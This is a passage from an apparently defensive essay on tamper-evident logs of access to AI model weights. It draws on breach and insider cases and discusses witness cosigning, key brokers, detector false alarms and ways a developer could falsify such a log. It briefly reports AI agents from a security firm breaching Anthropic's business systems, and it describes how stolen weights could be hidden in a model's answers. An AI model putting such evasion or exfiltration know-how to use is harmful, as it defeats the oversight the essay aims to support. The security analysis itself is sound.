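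Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers. The logs were on those same servers, with no separate log server, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. They concluded that suspicious entries could support only tentative findings, and that they could infer nothing from the absence of such entries.

The certificate software signed blocks of its log, and a DigiNotar employee checked the signatures. All but two files passed. One of the two that failed came from a machine that was shut down on 20 July during an outbreak of rogue certificates. Its log lacked the usual closing entries, so the incident response, rather than the intruder, could have caused the failure. The file that followed the eight-hour gap passed. A log can therefore pass a signature check on a compromised machine even with hours missing, and a failed check may only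 mean that the log was not closed properly.

Other records were more useful. The logs listed 531 rogue certificates, but the databases contained only 332 of them, so investigators concluded that somebody had deleted database records. They could not match every log entry to a certificate because the log left out serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke certificates. A log entry about model weights needs a similar identifier, such as a hash of the weight file, so that investigators can match it with records from elsewhere.

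DigiNotar discovered the break-in through a daily automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its back office's administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when staff repaired it on 19 July, it revealed certificates that had no matching record. If it had been running on 10 July, it would probably have caught the first ones within a day, so automated checks also need to send a regular signal that they are still running.

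The firewall also logged up to 2 million connections a day and stored these records on a separate management server. It did not normally log traffic inside a segment, but when the intruder scanned the certificate servers' segment early on 1 July, it logged his attempts to reach its own address. Investigators do not list the management server among the compromised machines, although they made no complete survey.

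Requests from the victims' browsers revealed the full extent of the attack. A browser can check with a certificate authority that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar logged these requests with the certificate's serial number. The intruder could delete a certificate from the database, but he could not stop browsers from checking it. The log showed that DigiNotar had reported one rogue google.com certificate as valid 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95 percent of the requests came from Iran, where somebody was using the certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google. Routinely comparing the serial numbers in those requests with the list of issued certificates could have exposed the attack weeks earlier.

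For model weights, a firewall's measurement of outgoing data could serve the same purpose. If a terabyte leaves the data centre and no log entry explains it, the security team has reason to investigate even if every checkpoint is in order.

With minute-by-minute checkpoints held elsewhere, DigiNotar's investigators could have found out whether anyone had deleted entries after the log recorded them, but not what happened while logging was off. Because nobody could rule out further rogue certificates, browser makers withdrew their trust, DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011, and most of its certificates had to be revoked. A developer that cannot tell which weights an intruder copied may likewise have to assume that the intruder copied all of them.

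### Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Stealing such a key, like stealing model weights, leaves the original in place. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft and still did not know how or when it happened.

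In September 2023, Microsoft named a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, as the most probable source of the stolen key. The Stack's *A powerful key was stolen from one of the world's largest companies* quotes Microsoft's explanation that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. Microsoft soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but did not publish a correction until March 2024, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

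The board's account gives no sign that the intruders edited Microsoft's logs of the theft. The evidence had expired or had never existed, and a witness cannot restore entries that the operator has deleted. Because logs were kept for only 30 days, it was also unclear whether the email intrusion had begun earlier than Microsoft first announced. A weight-access log is small enough to keep for much longer. At one kilobyte per entry, the imagined developer's log would grow by about 7 gigabytes a year. If the developer still had to delete old entries, it could use Crosby and Wallach's design to prove that it had removed only those that an agreed rule allowed.

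Even a perfect record of the tokens that Microsoft issued would not have contained the forged ones, because the intruders made them on their own equipment. A weight-access log built into a key broker has the same limit. An intruder who steals a decryption key and an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt the weights elsewhere without creating another log entry. The developer should therefore also log access to the keys and replace them regularly. After an outage in 2021, Microsoft had stopped replacing the type of key that the intruders used, which is why one from 2016 still worked.

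The US State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of every access to its mailboxes. Its security team had written an alert for unusual access by applications, and it went off in June 2023. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Government analysts later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in the log. Even with forged tokens, they had to open the mailboxes through a system that recorded the access.

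Few other victims had this evidence. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium license, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail. The Commerce Department got the logging only after the break-in, and Microsoft had no earlier entries to give it. This is a reason for AI developers to record every access by default and pay someone to review the records.

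### Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into the sales, personnel and IT systems of the AI developer Anthropic in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software.

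Anthropic said the agents had not accessed model weights or source code, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary. The company also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. The agents did reach other material, including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages.

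The denial about the weights may well be right, but an outsider cannot check it without Anthropic's records. DigiNotar's investigators could not make this kind of claim, because it depends on the absence of entries. To support such a denial, the imagined developer could give a reviewer all of the roughly 10,000 entries for those 12 hours, along with the cosigned checkpoints from before and after. The reviewer could confirm that nobody had removed or changed an entry after a witness cosigned it, then look for any access the developer could not explain. To rule out an unlogged copy, the reviewer would also need the key broker's heartbeats and the firewall's traffic records.

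The speed of the intrusion is another reason for frequent checkpoints. If checkpoints were daily, agents that also took over the log's host could break in, copy the weights and rewrite the log before the next checkpoint.

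## Insiders who misuse access they were granted

An insider doesn't need to break into the log's host, because a truthful entry about a theft can look like ordinary work. In entry 7,300,009 of the imagined developer's log, an engineer copies the complete weights to a private laptop. Her account is genuine, the key broker gave her the key under the developer's own rules, and the entry accurately describes what she did. The witnesses check only that the log has grown correctly, so they will cosign as usual. To recognize the theft from the entry, a reader has to know what she was supposed to be doing that day.

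As with an intruder, the developer is the victim and wants to catch the culprit, so its own staff can do the reading. (Insiders who run the log, and executives who can give its readers orders, have powers that an ordinary engineer lacks.)

### The uploads Google had already logged

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that an accurate log can go unread for a long time. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential designs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google logged file transfers from its network, and both software and human analysts searched its security records for signs of misconduct. Before uploading the material, Ding copied it into a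 note-taking program and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently did not look for them. Three weeks later Google learned, from what The Wire China describes as a tip, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google searched his network history only after that, and found the thousand files he had uploaded earlier, the first of them 19 months before.

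The search succeeded because Google still had the records. If it had kept them for only 30 days, as in the Microsoft case, it would have had no record of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023. But an alarm about one event is a good reason to check everything else the same person has done, and Google could have run the same search on 8 December, or a year earlier.

Google also compared badge scans at its doors with employees' login locations, and alerted its security team when somebody seemed to be in two places at once. While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned his badge at the office on three days. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding had asked a former intern to do it. Camera footage exposed the arrangement. A badge log is therefore independent of an engineer only if no colleague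 will falsify it as a favour.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires a link to a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the evidence proved what Ding took but not that he meant to help the Chinese state. The judge saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing.

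Access records can prove that somebody took a file, but they provide little evidence of whom he took it for. Prosecutors relied on investor presentations and an application to a Chinese talent program to show that, and the judge found even these insufficient.

A weight-access log would probably have caught nothing here, because Ding took designs for chips and data-centre software rather than weights. If Google had extended such a log to design documents, it would have recorded him opening files his job allowed him to open. Google's own records already showed the uploads, but nobody there asked in 2022 why an engineer was sending confidential files to a personal account.

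### What an entry has to tell the reader

A reviewer can ask that question only if the entry contains enough to prompt it. Here are two versions of the same event:

```
Bare:    account eval-runner, read weights, success

Fuller:  account eval-runner, started by engineer 212
         approved by engineer 87
         purpose: trace a fault in one weight file
         weights: model M, all files
         volume: 1.0 terabyte
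         destination: laptop 0932
```

The bare entry could describe any of the thousands of routine reads that programs make every day. In the fuller entry, the stated reason does not fit the access, because tracing a fault in one file does not require all of them, and a laptop is an unusual place to do that work.

Programs cause nearly all access events, so the account name in a log entry may show only which program ran. The entry therefore also has to name the person who started the program or last changed its instructions. The same applies to an AI agent that works for an engineer. Without that name, an insider can use the backup account to copy the weights, and the entry will look like one from a routine nightly backup.

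The approver's name gives the reviewer a second person to question. The name is of little use if the requester can type it in, so the approver should sign the request with her own key.

If a developer requires a stated purpose in advance, and witnesses cosign the entry within a minute, an insider can still lie, but he has to do so before he knows what anyone will ask. He cannot change his story later without contradicting the log. Ding, by contrast, gave his explanation after Google had found the December uploads. Cosignatures help against insiders mainly by holding them to their first account. They also stop a friendly administrator from deleting the entry and make it harder for an accused engineer to argue that the company invented it.

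The last three fields show whether the access fits the purpose. The reviewer should check each person's total volume over weeks as well as single entries, since a hundred partial copies can amount to a whole model. The destination field records only the first machine to receive the weights, and no log format can show where they went next.

### Who should read the entries

Someone who reviews the log for misuse by insiders needs permission to read the entries, must work outside the suspect's chain of command, and must use methods the suspect doesn't know.

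The suspect's manager often understands the work best, so the reviewer will need to consult her. But she may have approved the access and would look careless if it turned out to be a theft. She may also like the suspect. The decision to investigate should therefore belong to someone who doesn't report to her, such as an analyst in the security department. That person can work for the developer, unless the developer itself is the suspect.

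Staff can know that the log exists and what it records, which may deter some of them, but they should not know which patterns set off an alarm. An insider who learns that the developer flags copies above 100 gigabytes will make smaller ones. Random checks avoid this problem because there is no rule to learn. If the reviewer checks a random tenth of all copies, she has a 65 percent chance of checking at least one of an insider's ten improper copies. The log should also record what the reviewer reads, because a list of everyone who can copy the weights would be valuable to a spy.

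### Ten bad events among 7.3 million

The imagined developer produces 7.3 million access events a year, far more than anyone can read, so it needs software to select the suspicious ones. Suppose ten of them are malicious. Suppose also that the detector flags 90 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, which sounds like good performance. The share of alarms that are real is

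```
          d × m
-------------------------
d × m  +  f × (N − m)
```

where N is the number of events, m the number of malicious ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The detector finds nine of the ten, but it also raises about 7,300 false alarms, or 20 a day.

Now suppose the developer runs the same detector only on bulk copies, meaning copies of all or most of a model. There are 50 of these a day, or 18,250 a year, and they include all ten malicious events.

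| | All access events | Bulk copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 7,300,000 | 18,250 |
| Malicious events | 10 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 7,300 | about 18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 812 | 1 in 3 |

At half an hour per alarm, the first arrangement takes about 3,650 hours a year. That would occupy two full-time analysts, who would go months between real cases and may stop looking closely after a few hundred false alarms in a row. The second takes less than 14 hours a year, and an analyst who finds a thief in every third case will take the next alarm seriously. The State Department's security team discovered the theft of its email by investigating an alert with a history of false alarms, but a developer shouldn't count on analysts to be that persistent 7,300 times a year.

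The detector is equally good in both cases. The improvement comes from assuming that every theft is a bulk copy, which the developer has to make true by closing the other routes. If five of the ten thefts use other routes, a detector that checks only bulk copies will find four or five instead of nine. With only 50 bulk copies a day, the developer could also do without a detector, because one analyst spending five minutes on each could review them all in a little over four hours.

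The 90 percent figure must also be interpreted carefully when one insider commits many thefts. If each of Ding's 1,000 uploads had had an independent 1 percent chance of drawing attention, the chance that all would go unnoticed would have been about 1 in 23,000. Yet even the last upload went unnoticed for almost eight months, so the chances were almost certainly not independent, and the same gap in detection probably hid all the uploads. A developer should test its detector against different methods of theft, not just many examples of the same one.

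### No key without an entry

All of this depends on access being logged, and an insider may know how to avoid the points where it is recorded. Cryptographers have proposed making decryption impossible without a log entry. Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017) describes a protocol that forces anyone who decrypts a file to leave information about the decryption, which they cannot suppress without detection. The protocol relies on a trusted hardware device. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) gives the steps for a related scheme, in which several trustees each hold a share of the key and use it only after checking a log.

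The imagined developer could store its weights encrypted, put the key in such a device, and let the device remember the last root of the log that it saw. An engineer who needs the weights would then go through five steps:

1. She signs a request naming the weights, the approver, the purpose and the destination.
2. The log operator adds the request to the log and issues a checkpoint, which the witnesses cosign.
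3. She sends the device her request, the checkpoint, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof that starts from the root the device remembers.
4. The device verifies the signatures and both proofs. If anything fails, it keeps the key.
5. It saves the new root and releases the key to the machine named in the request.

In the log of four entries built by hand, the device stores R4 and the request becomes entry 5. The device hashes the request to get h5, computes H(R4, h5) and compares the result with the signed root R5. If the two match, the request is in the log and the first four entries have not changed, so in this small case one comparison serves as both proofs.

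In the 2023 scheme, the trustees check that the log contains the request and that entries have only been added since they last saw it. A dishonest log operator could still show the device one version of the log and the reviewer another. Requiring the witnesses' cosignatures, as in step 2, guards against this. It adds a short wait, which averages half a minute if the developer issues one checkpoint a minute.

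Because the log entry has to come before decryption, nobody can decrypt the weights through the device without leaving an entry, and an insider cannot take the weights first and then make the entry disappear. The log may contain requests that never led to decryption, for instance because a machine crashed before the key arrived, but these extra entries are harmless.

The guarantee covers only decryption through the device. It assumes that nobody can extract the key or alter the device's software, that no other copy of the key exists, and that no unencrypted copy of the weights is within reach. The last condition is hard to meet because training produces the weights unencrypted in the memory of the training machines. A machine that has received the key could also keep it and decrypt again without a new request. To prevent this, the developer would need machines that cannot pass the key on,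 or a new key for every copy of the weights. The device guarantees that the reviewer has a record to read, but it can't verify the stated purpose, and she may not recognise a lie.

Splitting the key among trustees avoids depending on a single device, but enough trustees acting together could decrypt the weights without logging anything. The trustees should therefore be people who have little opportunity or reason to conspire.

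Programs cause nearly all of the 20,000 daily events, and their individual requests would be mostly repetitive. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system for analysing users' data that suggests a way to avoid reviewing each one. A key service gives decryption keys only to programs listed in an access policy, and users' devices encrypt their data for the service only after verifying that the policy and the service's software appear in a public log. A weight-access log could similarly hold one approved policy for the program that loads the weights to answer questions. The log would still record every loading, but the reviewer could concentrate on changes to the policy and on requests from people.

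### Two approvals, two people in the room

Another defence is to make sure that no insider can act alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes this. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, at which a developer could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The nonprofit task force behind the draft includes security engineers from frontier developers and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

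The draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. It also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Vetting ranges from basic checks at the lowest level to interviews with the employee and with verified references at the top two. Monitoring ranges from periodic checks to intensive observation of what people do on restricted systems. Only staff at the highest level may enter, without an escort, the areas that hold protected information, and even they may not work there alone, under a rule called two-person integrity.

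When two people must approve each access, any misuse in an accurate log entry involved either a conspiracy or an approver who failed to look, whereas with a single approval it may have involved only one dishonest person. The reviewer can also question the two people separately. The device that holds the key should check both signatures itself before the copy starts, because otherwise an engineer could start it alone and collect the second approval afterwards.

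An approver who handles fifty requests a day soon stops reading them, so the developer has to reserve second-person approval for events that deserve it. Spending one minute on each of the 20,000 daily events would take a second person 333 hours a day. Spending five minutes on each of the 50 bulk copies would be manageable.

Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights. A limit of 100 megabits per second, for example, would lengthen the time to copy a terabyte from 13 minutes to 22 hours, which would give a reviewer time to read the log entry and stop the transfer. This may be the draft's most useful complement to a log, because even a perfect reviewer is of little help if she reads the entry after the copying has finished.

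The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough against such an opponent. A company cannot investigate its employees as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that governments may need to take part.

### Theft through a model's answers

A server that answers users' questions leaves only one routine entry in the log, when it loads the weights. An insider or intruder who controls that server might then hide pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers without causing another access event. A developer that sends users hundreds of gigabytes of answers every day cannot simply cut the connection.

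Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, using random numbers generated from a known starting value called a seed. A separate, isolated server can therefore take the same prompt and seed and calculate how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token. Honest answers don't always match exactly, because machines differ slightly in their numerical results. Rinberg and colleagues measured this normal variation so that the check can flag answers that vary more.

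The method was tested on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity could still carry hidden information, which slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the developer may have noticed the theft or released a better model.

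Their abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 in 100, while their list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. A service that answers millions of questions would produce a hundred times as many false alarms at the higher rate.

The check also depends on a second log. The verifying server can recalculate only the answers it has a record of, so it needs a complete and accurate copy of the prompts, seeds and answers, captured at a point that the suspect server doesn't control. If the suspect server supplies the records itself, it can leave out the answers that matter, just as entries can be left out of the access log. A developer could have witnesses countersign the second log as well, but it would be far larger than the access log and full of users' private conversations.

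### The recorder in the conference room

Some insider cases don't involve access to the weights. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, reports that a security team found the thumb-sized device on 30 September during a routine sweep. Ifeng, a Chinese news outlet, reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

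The physical search found the microphone, which no log of computer activity could have shown. A weight-access log would have recorded nothing because a microphone doesn't access the weights.

The prosecution's account does include some activity that a broader access log might have recorded. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing alleges that the engineer used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the allegation is true, the searches resemble Ding's file accesses, because the engineer used a genuine account and a working tool, and any log entries would be accurate. A reviewer might well not have flagged them, since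 many people in a large company have reason to ask who is travelling where.

Broad permissions make misuse harder to identify in a log, because if everyone may read everything, a reviewer has no rule for judging an entry. AsiaOne's sources say that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Narrow permissions reduce what an insider can take and make unusual requests easier to notice. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson about tighter controls on employee access.

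According to Cross, prosecutors also allege that the engineer used a workplace tool and his spouse's chatbot account to research how to build and hide recording devices. OpenAI could have monitored the workplace tool, but an employer would have to watch its employees' families to monitor the spouse's account as well.

### Is this surveillance of staff?

Employees could reasonably object that a log which names them, states their purposes and goes to a secret reviewer is surveillance, and it is for the few people who can copy a complete model. But a weight-access log covers less than many security programs do, because it records people only when they or their programs access the weights. An employee who writes code, answers email or chats with the model leaves no entry.

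The danger is that the monitoring will expand. Google's database combined badge times, login locations and authentication records, and Ding's appearance at an investor conference finally exposed him. After a case like that, a developer will be tempted to collect travel plans, private messages and outside contacts too. Some of this might catch a thief, but collecting it on everyone would also bring back the problem of the 7.3 million events, because most of what it turned up would be innocent.

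A false alarm takes up analysts' time and also leads an investigator to question an employee who has done nothing wrong, perhaps about an access she barely remembers. Cutting false alarms from 7,300 a year to 18 therefore protects the staff as well as the budget. The five levels proposed by Thiergart and colleagues follow the same principle by reserving intensive monitoring for people with the most dangerous access, though monitoring at the top level goes well beyond what an access log records.

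A developer can limit the intrusion further. It can tell staff exactly which events it logs, keeping only the alarm rules secret, and forbid managers from using the entries to judge performance. The reviewer can see numbers instead of names, as in the fuller entry above, and learn who engineer 212 is only after a second reviewer confirms an alarm. An engineer under suspicion should be able to see the entries about her, with proofs that nobody has changed them since the witnesses cosigned. If her own hardware key signs her requests, the log can also clear her when somebody else has used her account.

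Whistleblowers are the insiders most at risk from the log. An employee who believes that the developer is lying to a regulator about its weights may have to consult the log to prove it, and the developer's reviewer would see her do so. If nobody else reads the log, a system built to catch thieves could first help the company identify its critics. The developer should therefore let employees take such concerns, without a manager's permission, to someone outside the company who can read the same entries.

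## Developers that misstate their own custody record

An honest developer helps investigators catch an intruder or an insider. If the developer misstates its own custody record, investigators are working against the party that writes the log, holds its signing key and decides which events to capture. The company is then the suspect, acting through people with authority over the log, such as an executive who orders the security team to leave out a transfer.

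A developer might hide a theft because the news could drive away customers and investors, or because it would have to admit that its security was worse than promised. It might hide an undeclared copy, such as one of a dangerous model that it had agreed to delete but wanted to keep for research. It might also send weights to a buyer or country in breach of a contract or export rules. Some false records are mistakes, because a large company can lose count of its copies. The log alone won't show whether a wrong figure was a lie.

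### What regulators and partners can see

A regulator wants to know about every copy of the weights and, depending on the law, can demand documents, enter buildings and impose penalties. But it has hardly any records of its own, because it doesn't handle the weights. A business partner, such as a cloud provider that stores the weights or a company licensed to run them, knows exactly what it received and when, but usually has no right to look into the developer's dealings with anyone else.

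Each therefore has something the other lacks, and a developer with something to hide benefits if they never talk. A partner may also have reasons to keep quiet. For example, if it paid for a forbidden copy, it won't complain that the log omits that copy.

### Four ways to falsify the log

Suppose that on 3 March the imagined developer sends a complete copy of its best model to a data centre in a country that export rules bar from receiving it. The partner that runs the data centre expects the log to contain an entry for the transfer. The developer wants the regulator to see a log without that entry.

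The developer could keep two versions of the log, one with the transfer for the partner and one without it for the regulator. From 3 March on, the versions have different roots, so an honest witness that has cosigned one will refuse the other. Anyone who obtains conflicting checkpoints can also prove the deceit. This split view is risky for the developer, which would sign 2,880 checkpoints a day across the two versions and have to keep each one from the wrong audience. Cosigning does not catch the split view if the regulator and the partner rely on different witnesses.

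The developer could instead log nothing on 3 March, learn on 20 March that the regulator is coming, and add an entry dated 3 March. All three witnesses will cosign, because the new entry doesn't change any earlier ones. But their timestamps will show that the developer added the entry on 20 March, so a simple program can flag every entry whose stated time is more than a few minutes before its first cosignature. A late entry isn't proof of bad faith. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) mentions that in urgent cases the authorities may approve a request for confidential data orally and complete the paperwork afterwards. A sensible rule would let the developer add late entries if it marks them as late and gives the reason.

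Timestamps don't help if the developer prepared its excuse in advance. If entries are encrypted, it could log several versions of an approval every day and later decrypt only the one that suits it. The witnesses would not notice, but a reviewer who can decrypt every entry would find the other versions.

A developer can make an entry on time but lie in it. For example, it could record the transfer on 3 March but falsely give the destination as a data centre in a permitted country. Cosigning cannot catch this, but it commits the developer to the false destination, much as it commits an insider to a stated purpose. A shipping document or a cloud bill may later show where the weights went. False claims of deletion are harder to disprove. An entry stating that the developer has destroyed its last copy of a model is false if another copy exists anywhere, and no record of the deletion can rule that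 out.

The developer's safest choice would be to leave the transfer out of the log. The witnesses would see an ordinary minute with about 14 new entries, and there would be no signed statement to contradict. A key broker that releases keys only after a log entry is made doesn't prevent this, because the developer built the broker and may have kept another copy of the key. Cosigning only ensures that if the developer adds the missing entry later, it will be obviously late.

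### Witnesses that regulator and partner share

Suppose the regulator trusts witnesses A, B and C, while the partner trusts D, E and F. The developer shows the first three a log without the transfer and the other three a log with it. Each group sees a log that only grows, so all six can cosign honestly for years while the regulator and the partner hold different histories. Niels, a participant in the Sigsum project's mailing list, described this case in 2022. If one witness belongs to both groups, and the regulator and the partner both require its signature, the developer needs it to cosign both versions, which an honest witness will refuse to do.

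The overlap has to be larger if some witnesses may be dishonest. Suppose both audiences use the same list of n witnesses, each demands cosignatures from q of them, and up to f are dishonest. Any two groups of q witnesses have at least 2q − n members in common, so at least one honest witness sees both versions if

```
2q − n > f
```

A log that requires signatures from any two of three witnesses fails this test if one witness is dishonest. If it requires four of five, any two sets of signers share at least three witnesses. This protects both audiences against two dishonest witnesses, and the log keeps working if one witness is offline.

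The regulator and the developer's partners also have to agree on which log they are watching. Witnesses track each log by name, so a developer could register two logs, give the regulator one name and a partner the other, and have the same witnesses honestly cosign both. The regulator should therefore publish the name and public key of the log it recognizes, and partners should put both in their contracts. The regulator should also have a say in choosing the witnesses, since the developer could otherwise pick friendly ones.

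According to Niels, a single cosignature establishes little about a log's past, because it could be the witness's first. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. A partner should therefore keep the cosigned checkpoint from the day it received the weights and compare it with a later one from the same witness.

Niels also suggests requiring a log's operator to commit to a checkpoint before finding out which witness is requesting it, which would make a split view harder to maintain. The C2SP witness protocol doesn't allow this because the developer's server contacts the witness, so the developer always knows which version to present. A simpler remedy is for the regulator and the partner to exchange checkpoints, which they can do because checkpoints contain no log entries.

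### Records kept outside the developer

To expose an omission or a false entry, outsiders need independent records. A partner could refuse to accept weights without a receipt like this one:

```
Transfer 118:  model M, all files (hash of the weight files)
From, to:      developer's data centre 1, partner P
Time:          3 March, 14:02
Log entry due: by 14:04
Signed:        developer and partner P
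```

The receipt works like the signed promises that logs give in Certificate Transparency. After 14:04 the partner asks for an inclusion proof under a cosigned checkpoint, which an honest developer can send immediately. If the developer sends nothing, the partner has grounds for suspicion but no proof, because a hash tree's short proofs can show that an entry is present but not that it is absent. To prove the omission, a reviewer with access to every entry has to rebuild the root, confirm that it matches the cosigned checkpoint, and show that no entry describes transfer 118. The partner's signature on the receipt prevents it from inventing a transfer or denying one. Receipts do not help if the partner colludes with the developer.

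Even cloud providers and telecoms companies with no interest in the weights keep billing records of how much data a developer stores and how much leaves its systems. These companies usually can't tell whether an encrypted terabyte contains weights or old email, so an unexplained terabyte can only start an inquiry. A developer can also shrink the copy by storing each weight in half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat but fits a model with a trillion weights into 500 gigabytes. If the suspected developer runs its own data centres, most of these records belong to it.

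Hardware attestation moves part of the record-keeping into the chips. Each chip uses a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, to sign a statement about the software the machine is running. If that software also hashes the weights it loads, a regulator can learn which model is on the machine without relying on the developer's word. This works only for machines that take part, so it misses servers the developer never declared and weights stored on a disk in a safe. To find out which machines are missing, the regulator would need a list of chips from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

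Inspectors can look for machines and disks that appear in no record, as nuclear inspectors do with undeclared material. Weights are harder to find, because a disk is easier to hide than a reactor and a copy can be sent off-site over a network before inspectors arrive.

### Checking 40 records out of 200

Suppose a partner holds receipts for 200 transfers in the past year, and the developer omitted five of them from the log. The partner picks 40 receipts at random and looks for the matching entries. It misses all five omissions only if they are among the 160 receipts it leaves unchecked. The chance of that is 160/200 for the first omitted transfer, then 159/199 for the second, and so on:

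```
160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196  =  0.32
1 − 0.32  =  0.68
```

By checking 40 receipts, the partner has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one omission. It would have to check 90 to reach 95 percent. If the developer had omitted only one transfer, the partner would have a 20 percent chance of finding it with 40 checks.

A partner that only wants to know whether the entries exist doesn't need to sample, because two hundred inclusion proofs take up about 147 kilobytes and a computer can verify them in moments. Sampling makes sense for checks that need human work, such as comparing the destination in an entry with delivery papers or visiting the machine it lists. The developer must not learn in advance which records the partner will pick, or it could put only those in order.

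The 68 percent also applies only to transfers for which the partner holds a receipt. If the developer sent the forbidden copy to somebody else, even checking all 200 would reveal nothing wrong. A regulator that collects receipts from every partner and cloud provider can detect some of these copies, but a copy that never left the developer's own buildings produces no receipt.

### VAMS and the separation of roles

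Hicks and colleagues designed their proposed system, VAMS, for a similar problem. British police request records of people's phone and internet use from telecoms companies in 95 percent of serious and organised crime cases. No outsider reviews a request before the police get the data, but an auditor examines the requests afterwards. In VAMS, a police officer first adds a signed request to an append-only log. The telecoms company answers only requests that are on the log, and the auditor checks the entries for misuse.

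The log is complete because the police force and the telecoms company both have to take part in every access. An officer who wants data without leaving a trace needs the company's help. Hicks and colleagues assume that the two organisations don't collude, since if they did, they "could then simply bypass the system". That assumption is reasonable for a police force and a telecoms company, which have different managers and different legal duties.

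A developer both requests the weights, through its engineers and programs, and supplies them, through its storage systems. It can break VAMS's assumption about these two roles as easily as Crosby and Wallach's assumption that clients are honest, so copying VAMS's cryptography would not make a weight-access log as complete as a VAMS log.

The developer could restore some of the separation by making a cloud provider one of the trustees for the decryption key and requiring the provider's share for every decryption. The developer would then need the provider's help to hide an access to the encrypted copies. This safeguard would work only if the provider stood to lose more from being caught than it could gain by helping a large customer.

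VAMS also lets people look for entries about themselves. Each entry has a label computed from private identifiers and a counter, so someone who knows the identifiers can look up entries in order until a label is missing, while strangers can't tell which entries belong together. A partner could use the same method to find its own transfers without seeing any other partner's. But the developer would not advance the counter for a transfer it omitted, so the sequence would look complete, and the partner would still need its receipts to detect the omission.

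Hicks and colleagues say that evidence should survive if the organisation that produced it closes down, so log servers should not depend only on that organisation. If a developer deletes its log, any incriminating entries are lost, because the witnesses hold only hashes. A regulator could require the developer to deposit a copy of every entry with a third party, encrypted with a key that the developer cannot withhold.

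### Possible reviewers in 2026

Someone outside the developer has to read the entries and compare them with all these records. The closest thing to such a reviewer in 2026 was a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give the team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. A reviewer with such access could question staff and notice practices that are never logged. METR's task is to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which seems broad enough to include the custody of weights, but the assessments it published in November 2026 were about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research.

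Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

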